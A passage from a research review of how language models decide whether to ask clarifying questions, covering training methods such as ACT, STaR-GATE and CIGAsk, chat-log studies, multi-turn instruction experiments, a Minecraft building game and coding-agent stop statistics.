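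The models had learned something about when to ask, though. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well they chose to answer directly when the question was clear and their own answer would have been right. Llama 2 scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for choosing at random with the same share of direct answers. The training rewarded questions that led to better answers, so the model learned to ask when its own answer was likely to be wrong, often for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

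Copies of the base models trained only to decide whether to ask did somewhat better. By the same calculation, the Llama 2 copy would have asked for clarification on about 61% of the ambiguous questions and 44% of the clear ones. That is still a weak distinction. However, the task was harder than the ambiguity probes' task, because the clear questions here were ordinary searches rather than longer rewrites of ambiguous ones.

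One result does suggest that the base model's varied answers already contained interpretations worth asking about. For half of the 8,000 SFT examples, the possible answers came from human annotators. For the other half, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from the base version of Llama 2 with a few-shot prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a question to tell them apart. When they trained Llama 2 on one half at a time, its own answers led to a higher final F1 than the human ones (28.3 against 25.9), even though the test used human labels. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 and Gemma, which were trained on Llama 2's answers. However, GPT-4 identified the ambiguity when it wrote the questions and dropped cases where it thought at most one answer could be right.

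### Learning from fifty conversations

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used far less data in *Learning to Clarify*. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), is a version of DPO in which one reply in each pair asks a clarifying question and the other answers the request. The question is preferred when the request is ambiguous, and the answer is preferred when it is clear. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the initial rejected replies.

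During training, the model also writes its own reply to each request. If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, that reply becomes the new losing example. If it chooses correctly, the conversation continues with a simulated user until it reaches a final answer. The whole exchange becomes the winning example if that answer is good enough, and the losing example if it isn't.

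Chen and colleagues mostly started from Zephyr 7B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. They trained it on 50, 100 or 250 conversations from each of several datasets. One of these, Abg-CoQA, contains questions about a passage of text. Another, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables, such as "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. After SFT on 50 conversations, Zephyr answered this question with the 2019 figure. After ACT, it asked which year the user meant.

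The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for asking and for answering. Most requests are clear, so a model that never asked would score about 46 on PACIFIC and 47 on Abg-CoQA. "Ordinary DPO" means training on pairs in which the winning reply simply came from a stronger model.

| Dataset and conversations | SFT | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC, 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
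| PACIFIC, 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| PACIFIC, 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Abg-CoQA, 50 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Abg-CoQA, 100 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Abg-CoQA, 250 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 53.3 |

Fifty conversations were enough to teach Zephyr when to ask about financial tables, but 250 taught it almost nothing about when to ask about a passage. This may be because the ambiguities in PACIFIC, the financial-table dataset, resemble one another. For example, a question that doesn't mention a year is easy to spot when the table covers two years. Results on a third dataset, AmbigSQL, fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues made its ambiguous database requests by systematically editing clear ones. After SFT on 100 conversations, the model chose correctly between asking and answering 97.2% of the time, and using all 14,000 raised this only to 99.8%. The same increase in training data raised the share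 of correct final queries from 43.3% to 63.1%.

In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues applied ACT to two base models, using 50 PACIFIC conversations. Base Mistral 7B reached a macro F1 of 75.7, compared with 82.2 for Zephyr, while the much smaller Gemma 2B reached 62.7. So a base model can learn when to ask from very few conversations, at least about details such as a missing year. Shaikh and colleagues found that the recipe used to train Zephyr made follow-up questions rarer and less well timed, but Zephyr's higher score here suggests that the recipe didn't make it slower to learn when to ask. Zephyr's lead over base Mistral was larger in using the user's reply, with answers after a clarifying question scoring 57.2 for Zephyr and 31.9 for base Mistral.

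### Learning from one's own successful questions

Some methods train a model only on questions it wrote itself. The model can't learn from a good question unless it sometimes produces one, which matters for whether training selects an existing behaviour or adds a new one.

STaR-GATE, the method of Andukuri and colleagues, starts from Mistral 7B Instruct, a tuned model. GPT-4 created 110 fictional people to make everyday requests, such as asking how to prepare for a job interview. One is an astrophysicist at a remote research site, who would need advice on interviewing over a poor internet connection.

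1. GPT-4, which can see the person's description, writes an ideal answer for that person.
2. Mistral, which can't see the description, holds ten conversations of up to three questions each with another model playing the person.
3. The method keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable according to the original Mistral:

best conversation = argmax log p(ideal answer | request, conversation)

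4. Mistral trains on its own questions from that conversation and on the answer it would then give.
5. The process repeats with the improved model.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of new requests. The win rate fell to 65% and 62% when weaker models played the user, so part of the skill was specific to the simulated user from training. When Andukuri and colleagues left the model's own answers out of step 4, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

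It is less clear that the questions themselves improved much. In another test, the original Mistral wrote the final answers, using either the trained model's conversations or its own. Answers based on the trained model's conversations won at most 57% of the time, and only 50% by the third round. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model had not learned to use a conversation. If so, much of the 72% came from better use of the user's replies.

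In a smaller trial, Llama 3 8B Instruct filled every role, including writing the ideal answers, and won 65% of comparisons after one round. It won 66% when GPT-4 wrote the ideal answers. The trained behaviour evidently did not depend on knowledge from a stronger model. But both starting models had already been tuned, so the behaviour may not have come from pretraining alone.

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, looked at missing facts instead of unclear wishes. They took trivia questions that depend on several facts, removed one fact, and had a model ask for it. A second model replied with the fact that best fitted the question, chosen from about 40. A third then tried the trivia question again. They measured how much of the lost performance came back:

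recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score with the fact missing) / (score with all facts − score with the fact missing)

On 400 examples, questions written by one of the researchers recovered 84.4%, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o's questions. Toles and colleagues say in their introduction that GPT-4o reached 48% of the human level, but these two figures give 55%. GPT-4o sometimes asked for a fact it already had. For example, when told that Roger Egeberg had served under Nixon, it asked which president he had served under, but the missing fact was Nixon's years in office.

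Alexpaca is Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on 500 of its own questions, all of which had drawn out the missing fact. Training raised recovery on the full set of 7,404 examples from 26.9% to 37.2%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o. The model had up to 40 attempts to write each training question, but a version limited to one attempt still reached 35.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from questions the model could write on its first try, which is consistent with training selecting a behavior the model already had.

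Neither study can show whether a model learned when to ask. Every example in the Alpaca study lacked a fact, and Toles and colleagues say they did not address how to tell whether a fact is missing. In STaR-GATE, every training conversation contained at least one question, and the researchers did not test the model on requests that needed none.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward for timing

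Newer work uses reinforcement learning that rewards whole conversations. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained tuned Qwen2.5 models on PACIFIC, with GPT-4o playing the user. They called their method CIGAsk. Its reward has three parts. One is the quality of the final answer. Another measures how informative the user's reply was:

information gain = log p(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(right answer | conversation without it)

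A fixed copy of the model computes both probabilities so that the measure doesn't shift during training. The third part rewards asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets 0 for answering a clear request directly.

| Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC | Asked: ambiguous requests | Asked: clear requests |
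|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows asking, no training | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| SFT on about 1,300 conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Then reinforcement learning, answer quality only | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the timing bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Before training, the model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. When rewarded only for good answers, it asked few questions, though asking could have improved many answers. The timing bonus made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Its d′ was about 0.45 with the answer-quality reward alone, about 1.7 with the bonus, and about 1.8 with both additions. However, the bonus needs a human label for every request, so the model learned from the annotators' view of what is ambiguous.

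The model asked questions about 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same share, roughly 60% of all the model's questions were unnecessary. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same recipe, asked about only 3.1% of clear requests and 81.3% of ambiguous ones, so this much over-asking isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

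Zero questions after SFT is surprising, since Chen and colleagues got good timing from SFT on 250 conversations from the same dataset, though the starting models and the format of the training examples differed. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) also reports that SFT failed. On a writing task with missing information, Qwen-2.5 scored 0.50 before training, 0.46 after SFT and 0.65 after reinforcement learning. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found the opposite in their shop game. When a customer's request needed two questions, their SFT model asked exactly two before answering 89.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% for one reinforcement learning method. In one run of another method, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training. The failure of a single training method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

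### Transfer and over-asking

Li and colleagues also gave the PACIFIC-trained model general knowledge questions from two unseen collections. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one and 9.4% in the other, and its direct answers were as good as the original model's. They describe this as a conservative and targeted policy. The second collection consists of the same kind of Google searches that Zhang and colleagues used, about 56% of which annotators had judged ambiguous. Even if every request for clarification was justified, the model made one for at most about one in six of the ambiguous searches. The example requests were sensible, such as asking for the year when someone wanted to know who won the Oscar for best director "this month". But PACIFIC trains models to ask about missing years, so the model may have carried over little beyond that pattern.

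Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, found broader transfer but also more needless questions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths and medical questions with details removed, while a larger model kept a list of what was missing. The smaller model earned up to 1 point for a question that targeted items on the list, and lost 2 points for answering before the final turn. On a separate set of maths problems with missing information, its accuracy rose from 32.0% to 53.9%. It asked for everything it needed before answering in 83.5% of cases, up from 37.9%.

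They also tested the model on vague and clear agent tasks. It asked about 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The reported rates are all consistent with 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the rise in needless questions may rest on three tasks. One would still expect a rise, because every request in this training lacked something and the model was never rewarded for answering at once. Zhao and colleagues say the bias toward asking can be tuned according to how much questions burden the user.

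### What a small training set can show

The argument from small training sets is that 50 conversations contain too little information to teach a model what ambiguity is, so the model must have learned it already. The ACT result with base Mistral is the best case for this. But the number of conversations understates how much went into training:

| Study | Starting model | Training set | Help from other models |
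|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Base Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma | 8,000 questions for SFT, about 65,000 for DPO | GPT-4 wrote the SFT questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Tuned Zephyr; base Mistral and Gemma in a side experiment | 50 to 250 conversations | Gemini wrote losing replies; other models judged the replies and played the user |
| Andukuri and colleagues | Tuned Mistral | 25,000 pairs of person and request | GPT-4 wrote ideal answers |
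| Toles and colleagues | Tuned Llama 3 | 500 questions | A small model supplied the missing facts |
| Li and colleagues | Tuned Qwen2.5 | About 1,300 conversations, then reinforcement learning | GPT-4o played the user |

In ACT, each of the 50 conversations could yield many new replies, and the model learned a little more about when to ask from each judgment of those replies. Training therefore provided more information than the transcripts alone, though probably still much less than pretraining.

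A more serious objection, which also applies to davinci's fine-tuning on AmbiBench, is that a small training set may teach a simple rule. A model could learn from a few examples to ask for the year when a table covers two years. It would need to have learned in pretraining what a year is and how to phrase a question, but not how to notice that a request has two readings. The poor results on Abg-CoQA, where no such rule seems to be available, fit this explanation. They don't prove that the model lacked the ability to notice ambiguity, because the same training might have worked with more conversations or a stronger model.

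Testing on a different kind of ambiguity helps separate the two explanations. A model that learned only the rule about years should still miss names shared by two people, while a model that already had the general ability and needed only a little training to use it should start asking about those too. Davinci passed such a test after 272 AmbiBench examples, but it had to choose between two rules, not decide whether to ask. The PACIFIC-trained Qwen model, which did have to decide, asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten search questions.

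## How models handle underspecified requests in real use

Training experiments give a model requests already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and usually a simulated user who always replies. Real requests have no labels, and real users may ignore a question and often don't know what they have left out. Studies of models in use therefore can't always determine when a model should have asked for clarification, but they do show what people get from the model, the product around it and the developer's instructions combined.

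### Chat logs

Herlihy and colleagues drew 600 English requests at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model rate how underspecified each one was. It rated more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer depended on an important fact the user hadn't given. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another didn't know why a friend barely talked to them any more. The researchers had checked the model's ratings on made-up requests but not against human readers, so the share is a rough estimate.

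GPT-4 mostly answered these requests directly. It asked questions or hedged more often as more information was missing, but it still answered even the least complete requests directly most often. On made-up requests for recommendations, prompting it to check whether it had enough information changed little. Prompting it to ask about important missing factors made it ask too many questions, often more than three at once for the vaguest requests.

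In 2025 Shaikh and colleagues studied what happens after the first answer in logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users corrected the assistant or reworded an earlier request on about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. The assistants seldom asked questions that might have prevented this. 45% of their turns contained more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. Some of that extra text may serve to cover several readings of a request without naming them.

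A WildChat user's first turn had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding, but a turn that followed another such signal had a 30% chance. That doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next, because a hard request or an impatient user would produce the same pattern. The people in MultiWOZ also had different tasks from chatbot users, which may explain part of the gap between 23% and 7%.

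On RIFTS, the same study's test, tuned models scored 96% on messages that called for no question but took the right initiative on only 2% of the others. However, RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question because the forecaster predicted that the user would later have to clear something up. A list of common causes would probably be enough for that user, so predicting that someone will be confused doesn't show that a clarifying question is worth asking.

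### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

Developers who build applications on a language model need prompts that work for every customer. When a prompt omits something, asking about it isn't useful because the model is talking to the customer rather than the developer, so it has to guess what the developer would have wanted.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models guess unstated requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, from published prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and mistakes in models' outputs. At least one of three people considered each requirement important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and a script or a language model checked the outputs against the requirements. The language model's verdicts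 agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 44.7% for o3-mini, about a fifth higher than for Llama. But leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

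Models may have met some of these requirements by default, without guessing what the developer wanted. They met 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply in particular circumstances. A model that opens every explanation with a summary will satisfy a developer who wants one, without having inferred anything about that developer. A weather warning takes more inference, because the model has to recognise that the trip calls for one. GPT-4o extracted or proposed the requirements, which may also have favoured ones that such models meet by default.

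The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which models met unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as the rate for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. With the same prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that readers could skim.

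Yang and colleagues think that developers teach models the most common preferences after pretraining, which would explain why the models do well on format. The GPT-4o updates also support this explanation if the versions share one pretrained model, as their name suggests. OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to confirm that they do, and the study included no base models.

Listing every requirement in the prompt isn't a good remedy either, since accuracy on stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the prompt listed more of them. Yang and colleagues instead searched for the requirements a model needed to be told and left out the rest, which raised accuracy by about 4.8% over the alternatives, with prompts 43% shorter.

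### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A chatbot user can supply a missing detail later, so a wrong first guess need not matter. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models recover from one. They cut each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The first piece was only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later pieces gave the rate, the target and the melting.

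GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best, until the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. In a control condition, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. They tested 15 models, running every instruction ten times in each condition. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

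| Task | Full instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces of an instruction came over several turns, but by only 5% when they came in one list. The cutting and rewording therefore did little harm by themselves. Laban and colleagues also describe the fall as a drop from 90% to 65%, but even the best model averaged only 78% on full instructions across the six tasks, so the 39% figure is safer. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones. In the two models tested this way, spreading an instruction over just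 two turns was enough to cause the drop in scores.

The drop came mostly from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than with full instructions, but the gap between its best and worst runs for the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often do the task, but whether they succeeded depended on how the conversation went.

Laban and colleagues traced the failures largely to early answers. Models proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on that first attempt as new facts came in. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

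A further test supports this explanation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the user restated every piece in one last message, and 90.9 when it received the same list at the start. Since the facts were the same, the earlier turns must have lowered the score, though the test can't separate the effect of the model's own wrong answers from that of the conversation's length.

The simulated users were less helpful than real ones in one way, because they just supplied the next piece of information, while a real user would often say outright that the answer was wrong. But they could always provide every missing fact, which real users may never mention. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse.

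### People and models in the same building game

Chat logs can't show whether a person would have asked a clarifying question where the model didn't. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* compares people with models using 100 recorded conversations from a version of Minecraft. An "architect", who can see the target structure, gives instructions to a "builder", who places the blocks. The researchers gave several models the conversation up to a given point and recorded what the models did next as the builder.

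The people asked 182 clarifying questions and 218 questions that checked finished work, such as "like that?". The conversations contained 40 phrases that could refer to two or more things, such as "the previous one", but only one of these phrases was near a clarifying question. People instead asked about missing details, such as the colour of the new blocks or which way they should point.

The models asked about unclear references more often than people did. Sixteen of the 40 phrases referred to something in the game world. People asked about none of these, nor did Llama 2 13B with a plain prompt, but Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. When the architect wanted a tower "on top of the red end", Llama 3.3 70B asked which of two ends that was. Models also asked sensible questions about missing colours and positions, although the paper concludes that they did this less than people.

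However, the prompt told the models that they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required answer format had a field for one. The people were not given this instruction. The experiment therefore shows that some models can find the right thing to ask about, but not what models do by default. One person judged which questions were relevant.

The people may have been sensible not to ask, because a builder can remove a misplaced block in seconds. But not asking sometimes made more work for them. One builder misunderstood "now the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a large part of the structure. At the same point, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks.

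### Coding agents that stop to ask

A coding agent works on a user's files for minutes or hours, so a misunderstanding can waste a lot of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

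A Claude model sorted the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight stops was due to a vague request, although some of the choices between approaches presumably also arose because the user hadn't stated a preference. Claude asks more on complex tasks, which suggests some awareness of uncertainty, but these tasks also involve more decisions and more chances to get stuck. A better test would compare clear and vague requests of equal complexity. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

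New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A user who watches the work and steps in has less need for the agent to ask questions in advance.

### Developers' written rules

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. This is rare direct evidence of where this behaviour comes from, although the company doesn't describe the training or report how Claude behaved before it.

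OpenAI's rules are more detailed. When a user's intent is unclear, the *Model Spec* (2025, 27 October version) tells the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. The assistant should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When it can act in the world, it should lean more towards caution and limit the expected harm from mistakes that can't be undone.

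One example is a request to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotions. The approved response offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions so that the user can recover them. Going ahead without showing what will be affected is a violation. If a user asks a coding app to fix a memory leak and automatic changes are switched on, the model doesn't need to ask first, because the user has already given permission through the settings.

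A developer's written rules are weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, and that production models do not yet fully reflect it. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the rules. A model that ignores the advice to state its assumptions may therefore have learned to ignore it, or may never have been trained on it.

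### Why use doesn't reveal the training stage

Every model in these studies had already been tuned, and most ran inside a product or under a prompt that could change how often they asked questions. Shaikh and colleagues couldn't see Bing Chat's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds to every conversation. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, which may replace some questions the model would otherwise ask. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works.

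Two products built on the same model could therefore ask clarifying questions at very different rates, and a new prompt could change one product's rate without any new training. The multi-turn experiment comes closest to isolating the model, because its system prompt contained only what the task needed. But it included no base models, so it can't show whether early guessing began in pretraining or in tuning.

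Most explanations attribute models' habit of answering underspecified requests to tuning, but Shaikh and colleagues suggest it may begin in pretraining. They cite a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues in which models with no instruction training already tended to follow instructions, and they suspect that pretraining text contains many articles that do the same. If so, a base model would already lean towards answering, and tuning would have strengthened that habit rather than created it.

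### The case for guessing

None of this means that models should ask much more often. In theory, a question is worth asking only when the risk of a misreading outweighs the trouble of answering it, and several findings suggest that many vague requests don't meet this condition. People playing assistants asked for clarification as rarely as the chatbots did. In the building game, people nearly always acted on an unclear phrase and were usually right.

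OpenAI argues that an agent that asks users to confirm trivial steps could teach them to approve everything automatically. They would then probably approve a step that mattered without checking it.

Stating assumptions often resolves ambiguity as well as asking clarifying questions, with less effort. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent lists what it has assumed, including direct flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks once whether that is right. The user can correct several guesses in one reply, including some they wouldn't have thought to mention. Asking about each point separately would take several turns.

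It is less certain that users dislike clarifying questions. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people engaged with such questions from search engines and older conversational systems, and they call for similar studies with chatbots. They also found that clarifying questions were the shortest responses. For the most underspecified requests, GPT-4's direct answers were the longest type of response, padded with explanations and extended lists, so guessing may not save the user time.

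A guess also has to be easy to correct, and the multi-turn results suggest that it may not be. If the model keeps building on its first attempt after the user supplies the missing fact, correcting it takes much more than one extra message. Laban and colleagues found that restating everything so far on every turn recovered only 15% to 20% of the lost performance, so for now a user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one with all the facts in the first message.
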